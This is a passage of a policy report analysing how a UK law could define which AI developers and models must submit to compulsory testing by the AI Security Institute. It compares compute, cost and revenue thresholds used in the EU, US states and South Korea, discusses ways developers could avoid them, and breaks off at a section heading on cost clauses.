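# Defining which developers and models a UK statutory testing duty should cover

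## What a UK testing duty would do, and what its scope clause must settle

A testing duty is a legal obligation on AI developers to give a public body access to their models for testing. Britain has no such law, and the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models only with the agreement of the companies that build them. If Parliament made testing compulsory, the Act would need a scope clause to define which developers and models the duty covers. A narrow clause could let a dangerous model reach the public untested, while a very wide one would take up AISI specialists' time with customer-service chatbots. Since nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is before it is tested, the clause has to use other criteria, such as the computing power or money used to build the model, who built it, or its score on a public benchmark.

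### Testing by agreement

The government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its staff measure what a new model can do in fields where it could cause serious harm, such as hacking and making biological or chemical weapons, and they try to break the developer's safeguards. The minister for AI told Parliament on 12 October that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

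AISI's budget is about £80m a year, according to Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) summarises the speech in Doha on 5 December in which Metreweli compared that figure with worldwide AI spending of more than £2tn a year, a ratio of 25,000 to one. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the £2tn has nothing to do with the few models that AISI might want to examine. For a drafter, the £80m matters more than the ratio. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or roughly 15 a year. At that rate, £80m comes to about £5m per model, and the real sum is lower because the same budget pays for AISI's research. At 150 models a year, it would be about £500,000 each. A clause that covered ten times as many models would therefore need something like ten times the staff,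 or much shallower tests.

Agreement has been an unreliable basis for access. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release, and then dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, relying on the Telegraph. On the same day Narayan described weeks of talks with the companies and the US government to preserve AISI's access, which Britain had no legal right to demand.

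A month later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is "not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. A testing duty would fix only the lack of access. Incident reporting and a power to stop a release need their own clauses, which could have a different scope. Parliament might reasonably require fifty companies to report accidents but only five to hand over models.

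### From the promise of 2024 to the refusal of 2026

Before the 2024 general election, Labour promised binding regulation of the "handful" of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in weaker terms but named no bill. Ministers delayed the legislation through 2025, and the plans lapsed under Keir Starmer.

The question came back in September 2026, when Andy Burnham was prime minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee then heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, and immediately afterwards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, with AISI on the last panel (Business, Innovation, Science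 and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

*Guardrails for growth* followed on 18 November and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in UK law. It put the lack of any definition of acceptable harm first and the lack of statutory powers of access to models second. It also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment, clearer liability and protection for whistleblowers. The other two gaps concern models that developers use only internally and releases that nobody can undo, and both raise their own scope problems. The committee did not think that one law could do all this, and described five approaches that would have to work together, including a general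 duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea on the BBC on 6 December. He argued that the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a lag, from China, and that a legal step that deprived Britain of access to them would be counterproductive (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). It is unclear exactly what he was rejecting. Business Quarter took the target to be compulsory independent testing, while Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported the argument as one about slowing AI through domestic law. These are different, because a duty to hand over a model for testing would not slow anyone much, and the large American developers already do it by agreement. Whether they would leave the British market rather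 than do it under compulsion probably depends on what the law lets a minister do after seeing the results.

The evidence on lost access is thin. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece against new powers, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction, but the UK had no testing duty, so the figure cannot show what one would add. Reynolds's worry still deserves weight, and careful drafting of the scope clause will not remove it, because any worthwhile version would cover the few American companies whose models Britain would miss most.

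The refusal may not be final. Burnham told the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems and that nations urgently had to agree on this, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of domestic protections before those negotiations end.

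The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water, may also create a form of testing power, through an amendment the government tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to stop them recurring, with secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation to follow. On Smith's far broader reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company or a data centre could count as a critical supplier anywhere in the world, and the government could then require tests. How far the power goes will depend on the secondary legislation. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments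 on 24 November. A scope clause that took the same approach would base coverage on who uses a model, with the odd result that it could include a modest model in a power company's control room but exclude a much stronger one that no essential service uses.

### How wide each camp would cast the net

Labour's "handful" is the narrowest proposal, but it is less definite than it sounds. When the business committee wanted to question the leading developers, it wrote to four American companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A scope clause limited to those four would leave out every Chinese developer. Yet the same committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* that Chinese companies increasingly release models whose weights anyone can download, and that such models are hard to control after release.

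The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator of frontier AI. The proposal still covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time, but it would put a different institution in charge. A regulator with its own staff and powers could cover more companies than AISI can, and could keep the list of those companies itself instead of leaving it to an Act.

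Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went much further. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator, with a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others. The committee objects that powerful developers pass liability down to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, even though these deployers are often less able to spot or prevent risks. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, describes the proposal as regulating the entire AI supply chain.

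These positions partly address different questions. The human rights committee's examples are deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners, the flagging of workers for discipline and face recognition in public places. None of these needs a frontier model, and testing a model's capabilities before release would do little about most of them, because the harm comes from how people use the system. The scope clause of a testing duty could therefore be narrow without settling whether the rest of AI needs regulation. Ministers seem not to have settled that either. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

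A court could not yet apply any of this language, including the word "handful". The business committee's summary refers to the most capable frontier models and the human rights committee's to the most dangerous uses, but neither gives a figure for computing power, cost or revenue. Metreweli wants developers to open advanced models, including those with downloadable weights, to independent researchers before commercial release. She drew comparisons with aviation and medicines, but those industries have an advantage over AI because everyone knows in advance what counts as an aircraft or a drug.

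### Training, weights and FLOP

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first large training run, a computer shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word (a token), compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

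Post-training is everything that comes after that run. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can greatly change what a model can do, and a company other than the original developer can do it.

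The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into a model. For the first run there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13), the estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 475 years for that, and ten thousand such chips would need between two and three weeks. Laws abroad that use compute write their limits as powers of ten, which makes the scale easy to misread. 10^26 is ten times 10^25, so a developer that needs one month to reach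 the lower figure would need most of a year to reach the higher one on the same machines.

Two features of this process create legal problems. First, developers plan training compute before the run and can calculate it afterwards, so the figure is available before anyone tests the model. But it measures an input to training and is only an indirect guide to what the model can do. Second, a model is a file, and whoever holds the weights can run them, copy them or train them further. A model that AISI tests in March may therefore have different weights by June.

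### The decisions a drafter has to make

The law binds people and companies, so even a clause about models must specify who owes the duty. The clause could define a covered model and put the duty on whoever trained it or directed its training. Alternatively, it could define a covered company, by revenue for instance, and require that company to submit its models. Defining the company gives AISI a stable party to deal with, but it also brings in every minor product a large firm makes, down to a small speech-transcription model, unless the drafter also adds a filter for models. Defining the model brings in an unknown firm with a powerful model, but it leaves room for argument about who the developer is when one company trains the weights, another fine-tunes them and a third sells the result.

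The scope clause also needs a criterion for deciding who is covered. Training compute, cost and revenue are proxies for danger that a company can check in its own records. A capability trigger, which covers a model because of what it can do, is more closely tied to danger, but it is partly circular because someone has to test the model to find out whether the law requires a test. Under designation, a minister or regulator decides that a named company or model is covered, which requires no formula but depends on trust in the person deciding.

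The timing of the test matters as much as the test itself. The duty could begin when training starts, when it ends, when staff first use the model inside the company, or shortly before public release. Early access gives AISI more time, but the model is unfinished and further training will change it. Access at the point of release comes too late to prevent anything that has already gone wrong inside the company. The scope clause must also settle what counts as a new model when a developer updates the weights every few weeks under the same name.

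Someone must then decide whether a particular model is covered. Before its October hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed questions for the companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether they should be allowed to judge for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing. Some self-assessment is hard to avoid because only the developer has the training records, but with a numerical rule, an official with the power to demand those records can check the developer's calculation. If AISI made the decision, it would be determining the legal position of developers whose goodwill it now depends on. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) already describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

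Last, the clause must define the link to the UK that brings a model under the duty. The business committee noted that the firms behind most of the leading models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A duty limited to models trained in the UK would cover almost no models of interest. Applying it to models offered to UK users would cover the right companies, which would have a reason to comply because they want to keep selling here. It would have much less influence over a foreign developer that releases its weights online for free.

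### Standards for judging the clause

A good scope clause covers nearly all dangerous models and few harmless ones, lets developers know in advance whether the duty applies to them, is hard to avoid, and goes out of date slowly.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A clause that covers 20 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, would be an excellent result, even though it misses one dangerous model and requires tests of 11 harmless ones. Those 11 tests would take some weeks of AISI's time and cause the companies some delay, while the missed model could do far more harm, so it makes sense to accept a fair number of needless tests for each dangerous model found. There is a limit, because with a fixed budget each extra model reduces how thoroughly AISI can test the others, and past some point testing under a wider clause finds less danger than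 testing under a narrower one.

Nobody can fill in those numbers in practice. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are, and the business committee listed the missing definition of acceptable harm first among its ten gaps. A test is still worthwhile if the model turns out to be safe, because the purpose was to find that out. It is fairer to object to tests whose result anyone could have predicted. A drafter can apply a proposed clause to existing models and check whether the list of models it covers looks sensible to people who disagree about the risks.

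Developers near the threshold of a testing duty most need to know in advance whether it covers them. OpenAI can assume that any UK duty will apply to it. A smaller company choosing the size of its next training run needs to know before it rents the chips, and it cannot tell from a phrase such as "highly capable model". A precise threshold is easier to comply with than a vague standard, but it is also easier to avoid, because a developer can stop just below it or divide the work so that no single part crosses it.

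A fixed compute limit can become both too broad and too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers pass the limit, including some whose models are by then ordinary, so the duty covers more harmless models. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from less compute, and dangerous models begin to appear below the limit. Raising the limit excludes the harmless models but misses more of the dangerous ones.

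## Setting a training-compute threshold

The EU, South Korea and three American states all use a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. A UK drafter could copy one of their clauses almost word for word, but copying the number would be riskier. Those laws mainly require developers to assess their own models, publish documents and report accidents, which takes the state little work. Under a testing duty, AISI would have to spend time on each model above the threshold.

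### Why compute serves as a proxy

Legislators use training compute because, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it. By then someone may have stolen the weights or used them to do harm. Compute gives an earlier but rougher signal of ability. Larger models trained on more text have so far been better, regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. On Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 (2019) and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4 (2023), which was far more capable. Compute is a poor guide to which of two models is better when one used only twice as much as the other.

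Developers also know a model's training compute early, and the EU's legislators relied on this. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

A frontier training run is hard to hide. It occupies a large share of a company's chips for months, in data centres that use a lot of power. Belfield expects that the largest run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, and concludes that governments can concentrate on five to ten companies. To keep a run secret, a company would need its chip suppliers, power companies and a large staff to stay quiet about it.

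### Estimating a model's compute

The standard estimate, six operations per parameter per training token, needs a correction for many recent models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer divides most of the weights into groups, and the computer uses only a few of the groups for any one token. Idle weights cost almost nothing, so the estimate becomes:

training compute ≈ 6 × (parameters active per token) × (training tokens)

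Two older open-weight models show how much the correction matters. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A year later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

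6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on almost the same amount of text as Meta used for Llama 3.1, with about one-thirteenth of the compute, and Kimi K2 did better on most tests, particularly in programming. A threshold of 10^25 covers Llama 3.1 but not Kimi K2. An official who mistakenly counted all of Kimi K2's trillion parameters would get 9.3 × 10^25 and put it far above the threshold, so guidance has to state which parameters count.

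The formula covers only pre-training. Kimi K2 would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if its post-training had used more than twice as much compute as its pre-training.

### The numbers in force abroad

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold, 10^25. Crossing it creates a legal presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, but it has to argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold belongs in the category, in which case the Commission has to make the argument.

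California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 and no right to contest it. The count includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and counting rule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

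On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a law with this threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Act as modelled largely on the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's rule for counting compute almost unchanged. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies a yearly audit by an independent third party as the main addition.

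South Korea also chose 10^26, but crossing that threshold is one of three conditions a model must meet. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the model must also represent the state of the art and be capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The US International Trade Administration lists much the same conditions in its advice to exporters.

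| Law | Threshold | What counts | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Published safety information and incident reports, with more duties for large companies |
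| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Similar duties, from January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | As in California | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits for large companies |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Safety duties, if the model also meets the other two conditions |

Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, can change a compute total considerably. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters generates five trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes only 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The EU's rule includes both amounts, while the American wording does not mention data generation, so a developer there could reasonably report only the smaller one.

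A UK clause should count "integer or floating-point operations", as the American laws do. The EU text mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer that moved part of its training to integer arithmetic would lower its EU total without necessarily producing a weaker model.

It should also make clear that the number is a total count of operations. ZwillGen's summary of the Korean law gives the threshold in operations "per second", which is a measure of speed. The two are easy to confuse because laws sometimes use both. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

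### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They projected that global AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the projection 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

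| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals, but a testing body needs to know how many new models will arrive each year. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives a rough estimate. About 32 models would cross a 10^25 threshold during 2026 and 48 during 2028. For a 10^26 threshold, it would be about 17 and 34. AISI has been testing around 15 models a year, so a 10^25 threshold would double its workload in 2026, while a 10^26 threshold would keep it roughly the same that year and double it by 2028.

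The forecast fits the early data well. The research group Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace, the count would reach the mid-40s by December 2025, and the median forecast was 45. Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% interval. This supports the forecast less than a test on new data would, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

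Actual counts for 2026 are a less reliable check, since the leading American companies do not publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. South Korean officials believed in January 2026 that no model, Korean or foreign, met their criteria, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yet Kumar and Manning cite two publicly available models above 10^26 in April 2025, and their median for the end of that year was seven. The extra Korean conditions may explain the difference. Officials may also have had no compute figures from the companies, which would be more worrying for Britain.

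A UK duty could cover fewer models than forecast, because some will be available only in China and others may generate images or video and fall outside a definition of general-purpose AI. It could also cover more, because the underlying database includes only notable models and leaves out those that companies never release.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest model. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far, their median projection would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, almost exactly AISI's present pace. The interval is wide, from six to 35. A developer could not tell whether such a rule covered its model without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, so the regulator would have to publish a figure in advance and keep to it for a fixed period. One objection in principle is that if a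 certain amount of compute is enough to produce a model that helps people make weapons, that model does not become safe when another company trains a larger one.

### What compute misses

Rising efficiency is the most serious problem with the proxy. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below even the EU's threshold. Belfield admits that significant algorithmic improvements would greatly weaken the case for governing through compute.

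California's legislators tried to avoid this problem in a May 2024 version of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed. It would have covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The idea was sensible, but developers would have had no actual model to compare theirs with, because according to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had passed 10^26 operations even by the end of 2024. The final version of the bill went back to a simple numerical threshold.

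Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty, because developers can no longer treat post-training compute as negligible. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically uses under 1% as much compute as pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as having used about as much compute as pre-training. A threshold that counted only pre-training would miss about half the compute used to train such a model.

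A law that includes reinforcement learning still needs to specify which steps count. The model first generates many attempts at a task, and the developer then trains it on some of them. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating 20 trillion tokens of attempts takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on a quarter of those tokens takes another 3 × 10^24. The American rule probably counts the compute used to generate attempts, since it covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, but a developer could argue otherwise.

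Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to predict. A company that planned to stop at 8 × 10^25 may continue past 10^26 because the model is still improving, perhaps after releasing an early version. California's definition of a developer includes anyone who "intends to use" enough compute. This covers a planned run from its first day but doesn't make clear when a developer becomes covered if its plans change partway through. A UK clause should start the duty as soon as the developer expects the total to pass the threshold.

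The third weakness is that the threshold doesn't count inference compute, the computation done each time someone uses the model. Users can have a model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can improve performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, extra inference compute can substitute for an even larger increase in training compute before it stops helping. So a model trained on 10^24 FLOP might, with enough extra compute per request, perform like one trained on 10^26.

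Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. This would be hard to put into a statute. The amount can vary with every request, and once a developer has released the weights, whoever runs the model decides how much to use. The conversion rate between training and inference compute also differs from task to task. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would rely much on extra inference to avoid regulation, because it makes every request more expensive. The cost would matter less to someone who needs a single answer, such as a working attack on one bank. It seems better to leave inference out of the scope clause and make sure that AISI tests covered models with a large inference budget.

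Supporters of compute thresholds have a reply to much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Kumar and Manning rely on, describe the threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Crossing it does not establish that a model is dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view and calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

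The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, which a testing duty would only delay, but not for dangerous models below it, which never reach the closer examination. Parliament can't solve this just by choosing a much lower number. A threshold that included Kimi K2 would have to be under 3 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 at the end of 2024, and with compute growing fourfold a year, that number will have risen a good deal. A compute threshold can select the largest models with little effort, but it needs to be combined with another rule that covers unusually capable small models.

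### Closing gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote mainly about the EU AI Act and the American executive order, which Trump revoked the month after they last checked the data. Any British clause that set a compute threshold and little else would have the same gaps they found. One gap concerns inference, and the others concern work that a developer does in stages or borrows from an earlier model.

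The simplest way for a company to avoid the threshold is to train a model to just below it, stop, and later resume training under the name of fine-tuning. If the law counts each run separately, neither crosses the threshold. The EU's rule closes this gap by counting "cumulative" training compute. A UK clause could provide: "The developer must count all operations used to train the model, in every stage and at any date."

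Pistillo and Villalobos worry that this wording is too wide, since Hugging Face, a site where people share models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. They derive the figure from a scaling law for pre-training, under which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement researchers could reliably detect. A pre-training law is a weak basis for a rule about fine-tuning, since one of their footnotes cites a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

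A company that keeps training its own model has the records for every stage, so it needs no 15% allowance. The allowance makes more sense for an outsider who downloads a model and adjusts it, where the real issue is when the outsider should become responsible for the whole. (The EU's guidelines use one third of the original compute for that purpose.)

In model expansion, a less familiar technique, the developer adds new untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works, and savings in published experiments ranged from 20% to 76% compared with starting from scratch. A developer might report only the training done after the expansion. This wording would prevent that: "If the developer built the model from the weights of an earlier model of its own, it must include the operations used to train the earlier model."

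Pistillo and Villalobos would go further and lower the threshold for expanded models from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25, to offset the compute that expansion saves. This seems a mistake, because expansion is one efficient method among many, and a mixture-of-experts design can save more. If the law gave each method its own threshold, developers would argue about which method they had used, and the list of methods would always be behind the research. Parliament would do better to let someone lower the general threshold when training becomes more efficient.

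They also discuss model reuse, in which a new model learns from an older one and may need as little as a tenth of the usual compute. They prefer either to cover the new model whenever the older one was above the threshold, or to cut the threshold to a tenth for models made this way. The second option has the same weakness as a special threshold for expansion.

The American definitions may also leave a gap for companies in the same group. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute on the model. Both laws combine the revenues of affiliated companies but do not expressly combine their compute. One subsidiary could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, a sister company could continue the training until the total reached 1.2 × 10^26, and each could claim that it had stayed below the threshold. A court might well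 reject that claim, but a UK clause can avoid the dispute: "Operations carried out by a connected company, or by anyone on the developer's behalf, count as the developer's own."

However the threshold is worded, a company can keep its training compute just below it, at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This does limited damage if the resulting model is slightly weaker than one just above the threshold. It does more damage if the company puts the effort it saved into techniques that training compute does not measure.

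### Checking a reported figure

Every compute threshold so far relies on developers to report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check those figures. The UK has had no compute threshold.

A UK body could ask the developer for two estimates and compare them. One is the formula based on active parameters and training tokens. The other uses the developer's hardware records:

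training compute ≈ chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of use on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, and achieved roughly 40% of that peak. That gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15% above the 3.8 × 10^25 from the first formula. The two estimates are close enough to be sure that the model exceeds 10^25 and falls short of 10^26, but a gap of that size would leave it unclear whether a model reported at 9.5 × 10^25 was really below 10^26. To misreport its compute convincingly, a developer would have to falsify its training records and its chip records in the same proportion.

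Chip records often exist outside the company, because cloud providers log chip type, hours and power use for billing. Ansari rates these data as usable now. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The method can miss a run that a customer splits between several providers, and it does not cover the largest developers' own data centres, where there are no billing records.

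Electricity use is a rough check on those data centres, but AI training looks much the same on a meter as climate modelling and other heavy computing. Meters built into the chips would be better. One estimate that Ansari cites is that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to come into wide use, so a British Act passed in 2027 could not rely on them.

Most of the relevant data centres are abroad, where a UK inspector has no right of entry. The Act would therefore have to require the developer to keep its training logs and chip records, produce them on request and have a named director sign the compute total, with a penalty for a false statement. It could also accept an outside auditor's certificate. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 under its bill text, and the firms that do those audits could also check the compute total.

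OpenAI and Google have little reason to understate their figures, since nobody would believe that their main models fell below the threshold. The doubtful cases will be companies close to the threshold. The Act could therefore require a short report from any developer that passes half the threshold, which would give AISI a list of runs worth checking and some warning before they cross it. If a developer refuses to produce records, the clause could adopt a presumption, as the EU does, and treat AISI's estimate as correct until the developer proves it wrong.

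## Setting a cost or revenue threshold

American legislators have often combined a compute threshold with a monetary one, based on either the model's training cost or the developer's revenue. A cost threshold covers models that cost more than a stated amount to train, whoever trained them, while a revenue threshold covers developers whose yearly sales exceed a stated amount, regardless of what they spent on the model. A start-up that spends $150m of its investors' money on one training run and sells nothing is above a cost threshold of $100m but below any revenue threshold. A supermarket chain that trains a small model to forecast demand would exceed a revenue threshold but not the cost threshold.

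### From training cost to company revenue

SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100m of computing. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) tells developers to calculate that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes the $100m threshold as a way to exclude small companies' models. Because the bill joined the two conditions with "and", the cost test could only narrow its scope. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was dismayed that legislators had not written "or".

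Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

New York's legislators started from the same two conditions. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the first version of the RAISE Act also had a $5m threshold for distilled models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model. CSIS thinks the legislators were worried by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that reportedly cost about $6m. CSIS suggests they dropped this threshold because a rule tied to one technique would have missed cheap, capable models made in other ways.

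In early July 2025, California's new bill, SB 53, had only a compute threshold. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, describes an amendment that added a revenue threshold of $100m to spare smaller start-ups. The figure came from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing. Anthropic had also suggested an alternative threshold of about $1bn a year in research or capital spending, which the bill did not include.

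By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500m. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but didn't name who had asked for it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to any threshold based on company size. They argued that small developers can build dangerous models, citing DeepSeek, and quoted the expert group Newsom appointed after his veto, which called company-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Large AI developers belong to these associations and had an interest in smaller rivals carrying the same duties, but their argument is sound. Anthropic defended the exemption, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

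New York then dropped its cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the replacement as identical to California's. The final text from the New York State Senate defines a large frontier developer as one that meets the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500m in the preceding calendar year. Developers below that revenue figure must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

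The revenue test may not have excluded any developer so far. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, counts three models above 10^26, all from xAI and OpenAI, and both companies expect revenues in the billions. The true count is probably higher because the companies publish so little.

### What a cost clause has to count

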